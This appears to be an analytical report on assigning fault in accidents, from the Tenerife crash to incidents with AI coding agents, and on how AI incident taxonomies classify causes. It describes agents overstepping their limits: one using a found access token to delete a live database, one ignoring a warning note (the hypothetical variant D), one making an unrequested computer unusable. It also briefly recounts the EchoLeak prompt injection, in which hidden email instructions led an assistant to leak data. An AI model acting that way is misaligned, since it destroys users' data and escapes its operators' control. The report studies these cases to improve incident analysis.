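The captain released the brakes while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. Overlapping radio messages produced a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit for almost four seconds. The crew could then hear the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was not clear, and had to repeat the question. The captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes", and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

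Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), found that the fundamental cause was the KLM captain's conduct. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported it was still on the runway, and wrongly assured his flight engineer that the runway was clear. The Spanish inquiry listed "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. The Dutch authorities agreed that the captain had no clearance, but said he took off "in the absolute conviction" that he had one. They blamed a misunderstanding between the tower and the crew, which arose because both used the usual terminology, which was open to misinterpretation.

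The Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, lists the Spanish agency as the investigator in its Tenerife entry but gives the Dutch wording as the "probable cause" without attributing it. Someone who relied on that entry would count the accident as a misunderstanding and believe that Spain had reached that conclusion.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the captain's acts are judged one at a time, as Reason recommends. Releasing the brakes could have been an honest misreading, since he had asked for a clearance and received a message that contained both "cleared" and "takeoff". It was still a poor reading, because no one had said he was cleared to take off. Dismissing the flight engineer's question is harder to excuse, because the question had given him a reason to doubt. In this respect he resembles the agent in variant D.

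The controller has a much better case. When the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first listened to the tower recording together, hardly anyone realized that "at take-off" meant the aircraft was taking off. This comes close to a real substitution test, and it is especially persuasive because the listeners knew about the collision and most of them still understood the phrase as the controller had.

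The nearest comparison for the captain is a 2012 case in the Dutch Safety Board's *Take off without permission Boeing 737 800 11 October 2012*. A crew was told to line up on the runway, turned round, completed their checklist and took off, assuming they had clearance. The controller had expected them to leave the runway. No other aircraft was in danger. The case shows that another trained crew could make this kind of error, which is enough for Reason's most lenient wording, but a single case doesn't show that most crews would have made it.

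### How the wording changed

Although the Spanish inquiry attributed the accident mainly to the captain, two of its three recommendations were about language. One called for standard, concise and unequivocal wording. Another asked controllers to keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances and to leave time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. The third was to emphasize exact compliance with instructions. In *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, Philippe Domogala, a retired controller who chaired the international controllers' federation for many years, traces the phrase "line up and wait" and the restriction on saying "take-off" to the accident.

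The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, restricts the phrase "take off" in its *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007). Controllers and pilots use it only when a controller clears an aircraft to take off or cancels that clearance. At all other times they say "departure" or "airborne". Pilots must also read back every clearance to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway, and the controller must correct any discrepancy. ICAO requires stricter read-backs when a misunderstanding could be more serious, which is the same principle as asking more questions before an irreversible deletion.

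SKYbrary's *ICAO Standard Phraseology*, a guide for airline pilots in Europe, reserves the word "cleared" at airports for take-off and landing, and says that controllers always give the take-off clearance as a separate message. But it also lists remaining problems. Some pilots took the standard word "behind" as an instruction to get close to the aircraft in front, which led to serious jet-blast incidents. "To" before an altitude can sound like "two". One of the most common reasons aircraft in Europe stray from their assigned altitude is that the crew reads the instruction back correctly and then does something else. Reading back an instruction catches misunderstandings before anyone acts on them, but it doesn't prevent later slips.

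### Judging after the outcome is known

The substitution test requires an investigator to ignore the accident, which people find very hard to do. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one part of his first experiment, 100 students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in the early nineteenth century. Twenty read only the passage, while four other groups of 20 were each told a different outcome, so most of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. Those told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British won gave it 57%. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant.

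His later experiments are even closer to an investigator's task. In the second experiment, participants had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. In the third, they had to estimate how people who didn't know the outcome had answered. Both groups overestimated how much could have been foreseen. The third task is nearly the same as the substitution test, in which the investigator has to imagine what a peer who didn't know the outcome would have thought.

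Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists two failures and one success. Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from a preregistered study that Fischhoff's original experiment does not replicate well. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and did find the bias. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations, which supports the effect but suggests it is moderate.

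Outcome bias affects judgements of how good a decision was, whereas hindsight bias affects judgements of how likely an outcome seemed. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one pair of cases, a surgeon operated on a man's heart, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The two descriptions differed only in whether the man lived. The students had all the information the surgeon had, so the result was no evidence of the quality of the decision, but they still rated the thinking as better when the man survived. Across the studies, students who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such judgements, but outcomes still affected their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023)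 repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

Nearly every agent incident reaches a reviewer because something was lost, so the reviewer already knows the outcome, and that knowledge biases their judgment. Telling them to disregard it probably won't help much. Showing reviewers the session only up to the moment before the loss would work better, with sessions that ended well mixed in so that they can't assume each one ended badly. Anyone with complete agent logs can do this, though air crash investigators seldom can.

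### Where an inquiry should start

Many safety researchers think an investigation shouldn't begin by looking for the person who erred. In *Behind Human Error*, David Woods and colleagues argued that "human error" is a label people attach after the event, and that an investigation should start from it instead of ending with it. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, asks investigators to assume that what people did made sense to them at the time, and to find out why. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats accidents as failures of control across a whole system, including its managers, designers and regulators, and argues that investigators often call something a "root cause" only because they stopped looking there.

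The Tenerife captain was working under a Dutch law from December 1976 that had taken away captains' discretion to extend their crews' working hours. A captain who exceeded the limit could face a fine, prison or the loss of his licence, and the new calculations were too complicated to do in a cockpit. The Spanish investigators thought that the approaching deadline had affected the captain's decisions, and that his great prestige might have kept his two colleagues from objecting further. If they had stopped at "the captain took off without clearance", they would have missed these factors, and replacing the captain would not have removed them.

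Reason accepted most of this but rejected a "no-blame" culture as neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that a small number of people are reckless, that their colleagues usually know who they are, and that those colleagues would see a blanket amnesty as unjust. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued similarly in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that once a hospital has made it easy for staff to clean their hands, a doctor who repeatedly doesn't bother should face a penalty. But Dekker argued in *Just Culture* that who has the power to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it falls.

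These positions conflict less than their advocates suggest, since an organization can study the whole system and still dismiss a reckless employee. They conflict more over incident statistics, because Leveson's argument implies that filing an accident under a single heading will always leave out causes. That is a good reason to record several headings, but each one is still meaningful. At Tenerife, for example, the ambiguous phrase and the captain's reply to his flight engineer were both real problems that called for different remedies.

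### Operators who absorb the blame

Automation can also lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how responsibility can fall on a human operator who had little control over what an automated system did. The title compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

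One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed that a signal to close a valve had been sent. The valve had stuck open, but the panel had no light to show its actual position. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. The operators made errors in both cases, so her point is about how much of the responsibility they should carry. Because she selected her cases, they don't show how often this happens.

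When a coding agent causes harm, the user who approves its commands is the person most at risk of unfair blame. A user who approves a destructive command after sixty harmless ones has formally authorized it, but may have had no realistic chance of spotting it. The agent can also be blamed unfairly. It apologizes readily and has no reputation or job to protect, so a company that left a powerful access token in an ordinary file may find it convenient to publish the agent's confession. Investigators should be suspicious of any explanation that puts all the fault on the party least able to contest it.

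### HFACS and whether raters agree

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation. It is the best-known attempt to turn Reason's ideas into a scheme for classifying the causes of accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites HFACS as a model for its own framework and lists its four levels. Unsafe acts are the errors and violations of the people directly involved. Preconditions are the circumstances that made those acts more likely, such as bad weather or fatigue. Unsafe supervision includes planning an operation that was inappropriate from the start. Organizational influences include a company's budgets, culture and procedures.

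At Tenerife, the take-off was an unsafe act, and the low cloud and radio interference were preconditions. The Dutch law on working hours has no obvious place in HFACS, because it came from outside the airline and the highest of the four levels is the organization. Some later versions add a fifth level for outside influences. Agent incidents would often need this level, because a separate company may have designed the token or the deletion command, as Railway had in the PocketOS case.

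A coding scheme is only useful if different people code the same case alike. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but they would agree on some cases even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters read 100 incident reports and decide whether the agent or the instruction was at fault. Each blames the agent in 80 reports and the instruction in 20. They agree in blaming the agent in 70 reports and the instruction in 10, so p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would blame the agent in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and the instruction in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is much less impressive than "80% agreement". If each rater had blamed the agent in half the reports, p_e would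 be 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Studies have reached different conclusions about the reliability of HFACS. In 2001, Wiegmann and Shappell reported a kappa of 0.71, usually considered good, for pilots who coded 119 US commercial aviation accidents. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version at an air traffic control unit and judged it unreliable for that use. They found low agreement between raters, and also when the same people coded the same reports again months later. The pilots had an easier task because they sorted causes that official investigators had already identified, whereas the Australian raters had to work out the causes from incident reports.

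It also matters who classifies the errors. In 1992, British Airways began asking its pilots to fill in a confidential questionnaire about incidents, meant to establish whether they had made a slip or a mistake. According to Reason, many crew members didn't understand the distinction well, and the airline's analysts doubted some of the data. In 1995, the airline switched to open questions in plain language and had about a dozen trained volunteers from its flight crews classify the answers, which greatly improved reliability. This suggests asking an agent's user what happened and having a trained person classify the answer as "ambiguous instruction" or "agent error".

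### Substituting one model for another

Reason's tree needs some changes before anyone can use it on an AI agent. The question about drugs is irrelevant, and intention is harder to establish than it is with a person. The biggest difference is in the question that follows a failed substitution test, which is whether poor training explains the error. Poor training explains only some human errors, but it would explain nearly all of a model's, because a model's behaviour comes almost entirely from its training. Almost nothing would then count as the agent's own negligence, and most of the responsibility would pass to the developer. The question about past unsafe acts becomes more useful, because a developer can run the model a thousand times and measure how often it acts unsafely.

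The substitution test works better on models than on people. Investigators can't put a second captain in the KLM cockpit, but they can cut the transcript of an agent's session just before the deletion and give it to several other models with the same tools in a simulated environment. The transcript leaves out what happened next, so hindsight doesn't affect the result. Investigators can also run each model many times and measure how often it deletes the wrong database, instead of relying on opinion, which lets them state a threshold. If the original agent deletes the wrong database in 16 of 20 runs, it fails the test as Johnston words it when the other models do so in 1 of 20, and passes when they do so in 15 of 20.

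Where the investigator cuts the transcript can affect what other models do when they continue from it. In the PocketOS case, a transcript cut just before the deletion would already contain the token and the plan to use it. Other models might follow that plan even if they would never have searched for a token themselves. To judge the whole course of action, the investigator has to start the other models before the search.

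A more serious problem is that the substitutes may share the agent's faults. Developers train their models on much the same text and by similar methods, so several models may all take the first match, or finish a task when they should ask. If they all deleted the wrong database, the agent would pass, and the investigator would blame an instruction that any careful engineer would have understood. Members of a human profession can share faults too. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried them for that purpose, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

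Human engineers can serve as a second comparison group if they read the same transcript, cut at the same point.

| Other models | Human engineers | Most likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Delete | The instruction or the environment |
| Delete | Stop or ask | A failing that the models share |
| Stop or ask | Delete | A misleading situation that better models can handle |
| Stop or ask | Stop or ask | This agent |

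Without the engineers, the first two rows look the same. An engineer may stop only because of something they know about the workplace that was never in the transcript, so the comparison still isn't perfect. The investigator can check for this by asking the engineers which line made them stop. If they point to something in the transcript, the models had the same information.

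## How AI incident taxonomies classify causes

Most people who classify AI incidents work from news reports, and they seldom have a transcript to rerun or an engineer to question. They reduce each incident to a few entries in fixed fields. Someone who later counts the incidents can separate an agent that ignored a warning from one that acted on an unclear instruction only if the field definitions distinguish the two.

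### Whether a person meant harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced two taxonomies for the AI Incident Database. The first, described on the database's *CSETv0* page, has a field called "probable level of intent" with three values. "Deliberate or expected" means that the system very probably acted more or less as at least one of the people or organizations responsible for it expected. "Accident" means that the harm very probably arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. "Unclear" means that the evidence is contradictory or thin. Of 100 incidents, CSET's annotators labelled 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. Better evidence on the unclear cases could raise the number of accidents to as many as 96.

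This field records what the responsible people expected of the system, not what the system was trying to do, so variants A, C and D of the database example are all accidents. In variant B, the agent deleted the database labelled as the old test database, as its operator would have expected. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is "deliberate or expected", although nobody wanted the loss. Most annotators would probably ignore the wording and choose "accident".

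A separate field covers causes within the AI system.

| Value | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer, operator or others | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its environment or its inputs | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

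The counts add up to 118, so some incidents have more than one value. The definition of specification failure is at least as broad as the one She and colleagues use for misalignment. It covers both a mistyped name and an ignored warning, because both depart from the operator's true intentions. The 45 specification failures are therefore not a count of misaligned systems.

CSET's second taxonomy has no field for causes within the system. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the taxonomy's only question about intent is whether anyone "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI to perform the harm. If so, the annotator also records whether the actual harm was the expected one. Another field records whether the harm might have been avoided if the technology had acted differently. All four variants get the same answers, because nobody built the agent to destroy live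 databases and a different command would have saved the data.

The change fits CSET's aims. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the second taxonomy was mainly for deciding whether harm had occurred and of what kind, and for reducing disagreement between annotators. It reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so none of the recent deletions by coding agents has these labels.

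*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), by Mia Hoffmann, a research fellow at CSET, describes six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system for a harmful purpose |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system against its developer's intentions |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully |
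| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | A person working with the system does not catch or correct its errors |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended, but using it in a particular setting does harm |

One of Hoffmann's oversight cases is a voice-recognition system that flagged 97% of the recordings of an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled the visas of people accused of cheating. In an example of integration harm, a Starbucks scheduling program matched shifts to expected customer numbers and left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

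Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated, then checked them against a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, the harm was either by design or through misuse, but the reports did not show which, because outsiders usually can't tell what model was involved. The counts overlap because one incident can have several mechanisms.

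Most cases in the sample were classified as unintentional, but this may partly reflect one of Hoffmann's rules. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between the extremes. Outsiders seldom know enough about how a company made its decisions to place a case on that spectrum, so edge cases count as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. CSET's first taxonomy would have labeled many of these "unclear". The presumption is fair to a company that nobody has investigated, but the resulting statistic combines cases that someone found to be unintentional with cases where nobody could tell.

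The rule also doesn't cover the agent's intent, because each intentional mechanism requires a person who means harm, whether a developer, a user or an attacker. If an agent believed the note in variant D and deleted the database anyway, the incident would count as an AI failure, and so as unintentional harm. A high share of unintentional incidents therefore doesn't show that the systems involved were well aligned.

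### Which party and which fault

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now includes three schemes: CSET's second taxonomy and two that deal with causes more directly. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed one of these two, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, to infer technical causes from news reports that contain few technical details. In the process they describe in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), the annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer which methods the system probably used and which technical failures probably caused the harm.

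Annotators mark each label "known" if it is almost certainly right and "potential" if it is probably right. They also attach the passage of the report that supports the label and can add an explanation. In the first 41 incidents, they gave an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and 51% of all their labels, including those for goals and methods, were marked "potential." Few other schemes show so clearly how much of a cause is inference. But if annotators look to earlier incidents for likely causes, one wrong label makes the same label seem more plausible the next time.

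GMF covers only technical causes. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. The second would fit the token in the PocketOS case quite well. But as Paeth and colleagues point out, the database also includes incidents in which nothing technical went wrong, such as malicious deepfakes, and GMF is of little use for classifying these. The same is true of Variant B, because the agent worked correctly and a person had applied the wrong label.

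The MIT AI Risk Repository collects AI risks from many published sources. Its causal taxonomy has three fields, which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines. "Entity" is the main cause, which is an AI if the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, and a human if it arises from something like poor training data, malicious design or improper use. "Intent" is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

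| Field | Incidents out of 988 |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

MIT's taxonomy does not specify whose goal its definition of intent refers to, so it could separate variant A from variant D. In variant A, losing a live database was an unexpected result of the agent's work. In variant D, an agent that believed the note would have expected that loss, so an annotator could record "AI, intentional". But the page's example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, which suggests that the relevant intent is the people's. Two careful annotators could therefore label variant D differently without misreading the definition.

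The fields also record how a source presents the cause. That suited the repository's researchers, who were originally sorting descriptions of risks in other people's documents. It works less well for incidents, because a story headlined "rogue AI" presents the AI as the cause whatever is in the logs. The count of 699 incidents attributed to AI therefore partly reflects how journalists write about AI.

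MIT also sorts risks by subject, and two of its subdomains roughly match the distinction between misalignment and incompetence. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values, and 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness. Domain 7 has 261 incidents, and subdomain 7.3 has 253. If the two sets of labels are consistent, at most eight incidents remain for 7.1 and the three other subdomains together. These counts are not good evidence that misalignment is rare, because a news report of a deletion almost never contains the information an annotator would need to choose 7.1, and 7.3 is the natural choice for any system that did something badly.

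A language model assigns all of these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that gives the reports to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which summarizes the incident, picks the categories and briefly justifies each choice. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the reviewers' final consensus more often than the reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

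That result is weaker than it sounds because it is the percentage of exact matches, with no correction for chance, and a third of the ratings were for timing. The database labels 97% of incidents as occurring after deployment, so a rater who always chose that label would probably match on nearly all of the timing ratings without reading the reports. Separate kappas for entity and intent would be more informative, though ten incidents are too few to estimate either well.

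The share of intentional incidents also depends on what gets reported. It is 42% on the database's own page and was 51% in one version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. According to another page of the tracker, the intentional share has grown every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to humans. Over much the same period, incidents involving generated video, voices and images grew to around half of the total. Many of these are scams and faked videos, in which a person clearly meant harm. The rising share of human causes may therefore mostly reflect an increase in fraud rather than agents becoming more reliable.

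*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that use-related issues caused most of 499 reported incidents involving generative AI. This does not necessarily contradict MIT's figure of 71% for AI as the main cause, because the MIT figure covers every kind of AI system, including self-driving cars and face recognition, and "use-related" and "human" are different categories. Neither finding can be applied to coding agents.

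### Labels made for agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan designed their framework for agents. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include training data and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Contextual factors are specific to each use, and include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carried out the task, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

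One taxonomy divides cognitive errors into four stages, using the example of an agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent makes an observation error if it overlooks an existing part of the code, and an understanding error if it doesn't realize that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. Building its own form for card details when a safer one was available is a decision-making error, and leaving out error-handling code is an execution error.

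An incident that begins with an unclear request can fall into all three categories. Vague instructions are a contextual factor, under "lack of task clarity". Misinterpreting the user's intentions is a cognitive error, under decision-making. An underspecified system prompt is a system factor. An incident in which an agent misreads a vague request therefore gets at least two labels, and a third if the system prompt should have specified when to ask for clarification. The possible fixes differ by label. The user can word requests more carefully, further training might make the model better at noticing when it is unsure, and the developer can rewrite the system prompt.

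However, the double label doesn't show whether the misreading was reasonable. The list of cognitive errors includes drawing a conclusion from misleading information, as the agent did in variant B, and a careful employee would have done the same. "Error" is accurate in that the agent was wrong, but anyone who counts cognitive errors as agent faults would blame agents for operators' false labels. The substitution test, or something like it, is still needed to tell unreasonable misreadings from reasonable ones.

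The framework also depends heavily on logs. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a mistake, while the second is closer to variant D. The framework improves on those that don't separate these two causes, but in this case it gave no way to choose between them.

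Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems. It has separate entries for "misinterpretation of instructions", "excessive agency" and "incorrect permissions". The list works better as a checklist for engineers than as a way of classifying incidents, because its entries overlap. The PocketOS deletion, for example, fits both excessive agency and incorrect permissions.

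MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), after reading transcripts of such systems at work. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design and specification, "inter-agent misalignment", and faults in checking the result. Failing to ask for clarification, the central question in variant A, falls under inter-agent misalignment, where "misalignment" means a breakdown of coordination between agents. A "misalignment" statistic could therefore include an agent that guessed because it thought a question would waste time, even if there was nothing wrong with its aims.

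Cemri and colleagues reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between their annotators, higher than either HFACS study would suggest. Complete transcripts probably helped, since the annotators could see what the agents had done instead of inferring it from news stories. They had also refined the definitions together over several rounds, which can raise agreement substantially. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), two annotators deciding which software projects counted as agent systems had a kappa of 0.32 on their first attempt and 0.83 after discussing their disagreements and tightening the criteria. A high kappa reached this way shows that people who have worked on the definitions together can apply them consistently, but not that a newcomer with only the written definitions would do as well.

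Shah, Morovati and colleagues classified 385 faults in agent software, drawn from 13,602 reports and fixes in 40 projects. They assigned each fault one type, one symptom and one root cause. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software the agent relied on (21.9%). In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered.

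Before classifying the failures, the researchers removed reports that did not describe a software bug, including reports of user mistakes such as setting up the environment incorrectly. This was sensible for a study of bugs, but it excluded user mistakes from the root causes, so these figures are not evidence that users rarely cause agent failures. Any scheme can have this problem if someone filters the cases first, and a reader who sees only the final percentages cannot tell.

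### The four variants under each scheme

The table classifies the four variants under each scheme's definitions, assuming the annotator has the full log. Some classifications are debatable, especially for Microsoft's list and MAST, because neither was written for a case with a single agent and a mislabelled database.

| Scheme | A: two databases fit | B: wrong label | C: mistyped name | D: note ignored |
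|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy: intent | Accident | Accident, or "expected" if read strictly | Accident | Accident |
| CSET's first taxonomy: cause | Specification, perhaps robustness | Specification and robustness | Specification | Specification |
| CSET's second taxonomy: built or deployed to harm? | No | No | No | No |
| GMF | A technical failure, mostly inferred | Largely outside its scope | A technical failure | A technical failure, mostly inferred |
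| MIT: entity and intent | AI, unintentional | Human, unintentional | AI, unintentional | AI, either intentional or unintentional |
| Six harm mechanisms | AI failure | Integration harm, for want of anything closer | AI failure | AI failure |
| System, contextual and cognitive factors | Unclear task; misread intentions | False information; conclusion based on it | Incorrect execution | Warning missed, or goals wrongly ranked |
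| Microsoft's failure modes | Misinterpretation of instructions | No clear entry | No clear entry | Perhaps excessive agency |
| MAST | Failure to ask for clarification | Perhaps incomplete verification | Action does not match reasoning | No clear entry, unless another agent wrote the note |
| Agent-software faults (2026) | Probably excluded | Excluded as a user mistake | Included only if a bug altered the name | Probably excluded |

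Only the framework by Ezell and colleagues gives all four variants different labels. Microsoft's list and MAST can probably separate A from D, because each has an entry that fits A but not D. MIT's taxonomy can separate them if the annotator takes "intent" to include the agent's. Under CSET's two taxonomies and the six mechanisms, an annotator would have to enter A and D the same way even after reading the agent's whole log. GMF might separate them by the technical failures the annotator infers, but an annotator working from a news report would be guessing at the failure in both variants.

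CSET's second taxonomy and the division between intentional and unintentional mechanisms record only whether a human meant harm. That helps a lawmaker decide whether to prohibit a product or require better testing, but it makes "unintentional" a poor word to borrow when discussing agents. In these schemes, it means that no person intended the harm. In the database example, it means that the user or operator did not want the deletion. In an argument about misalignment, it may mean that the agent didn't realize what it was doing. All three can be true of one incident, but in variant D the third may be false while the other two are true.

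The best label for D, "Incorrect selection and/or prioritization of goals", is still imprecise. It covers an agent that knew the database was in use but prioritized finishing the task, which may be misalignment. It also covers an agent that followed the user's instruction over the operator's because it was confused about which ranked higher. To count misaligned actions, a project would have to split this category and would need evidence of what the agent believed.

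### One cause or several

In 2024, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent had broad access to that computer and made changes that left it unusable. Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show how much an agent's tools can matter. But the request also didn't say what the agent should do after connecting, Shlegeris wasn't watching, and the agent chose to continue. An annotator who may record only one cause has to leave out at least three of these four factors.

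Giving each incident a single cause label has mostly practical advantages. The shares add up to 100%, so they are easy to compare between years or products. Annotators have to decide which cause mattered most and can't just select them all. Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, many of them only potential, and a developer with one engineer to spare couldn't tell from such a list what to fix first. Agreement between raters is also simpler to measure when each gives one answer.

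When a taxonomy allows only one cause per incident, the rule for classifying incidents with two causes can determine the result. Suppose that among 100 deletions, only the instruction was at fault in 20, only the agent was at fault in 30, and in the other 50 the instruction was unclear and the agent also failed to check. If annotators choose the agent whenever both contributed, they attribute 80% of the incidents to agents. If they choose the instruction, they attribute 30% to agents. Two groups using these different rules could agree on the facts of every case, and each could have a kappa of 1 within itself. If annotators could assign several labels, they would record both causes, with agent faults contributing to 80 incidents and unclear instructions to 70. These counts add up to more than 100 because 50 incidents have both causes.

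Annotators tend to choose the cause that their own organization can do something about. For the same incident, a hosting company will cite an access token with too many permissions, while a model developer will cite a bad guess by the model. Ezell and colleagues accept this for factors on the border between system and context, and advise using whichever category better helps to find a remedy, or both. This is good advice for an investigation but a problem for statistics, because the same incident could be counted differently depending on who filed it.

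If annotators can assign any number of causes to an incident, thorough ones will find more than hurried ones, and a rise in "unclear instructions" might only mean that the annotators had more time. One remedy is to make them answer yes, no or unknown for every cause on the list, so that a blank can't be mistaken for a no. Kappa can then be calculated separately for each cause, which may show that annotators agree about mistyped names but not about whether a request was vague. The MIT AI Risk Repository has suggested a similar change to its own tracker, in which the model would score how relevant every category is instead of having to choose one category in each taxonomy, as it does now.

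Accident inquiries have long combined single-cause and multiple-cause classification. The Spanish report on Tenerife, for example, named one fundamental cause and listed others as contributing factors. An incident database could do the same if it published its rule for choosing the main cause and kept GMF's distinction between known and potential causes. In the Shlegeris case, the broad access and the agent's decision to continue would be known causes, and a fault in what the agent was willing to do would be a potential cause at most. Readers could still use such records to chart incidents by a single cause, and could apply a different rule if they distrusted the published one.

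## What incident databases and reporting laws record

An annotator can label only what the record contains, and for most AI incidents the record is a paragraph that an editor or a program wrote from press coverage. Most people who run a database or draft a reporting law decide which events qualify by asking whether the event did harm, and they seldom ask why the system acted as it did.

### How an event becomes an entry

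*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as a news article, from an incident, which is the database editors' summary of one event. Ten articles about the same deletion make one incident with ten reports. The summary records what someone has publicly alleged. The editors don't try to establish whether every allegation is true, so many of their incident titles include the word "reportedly".

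An event qualifies only if an AI system helped cause it. The editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The system need not be the main cause. Atherton and McGregor warn that passing this "but-for" test does not prove a technical defect or make the system solely responsible.

The test is little help in deciding who was at fault, as variant B of the database example shows. The mislabelled live database would have survived without the agent's command, so the event passes the test. An employee doing the same job would probably have caused the same loss because of the false label. But under the guide, only the system's action matters, not what a substitute would have done, so most editors would admit the case even though the fault was entirely the operator's.

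The incident database normally excludes ordinary inconvenience and errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, with no consequences outside. Had the PocketOS agent been right that its deletion would stay within staging, the event would probably have no entry, even though the agent would have taken the same risk. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. By the same logic, there will be no entry for an agent that stops before a deletion to ask which database the user meant.

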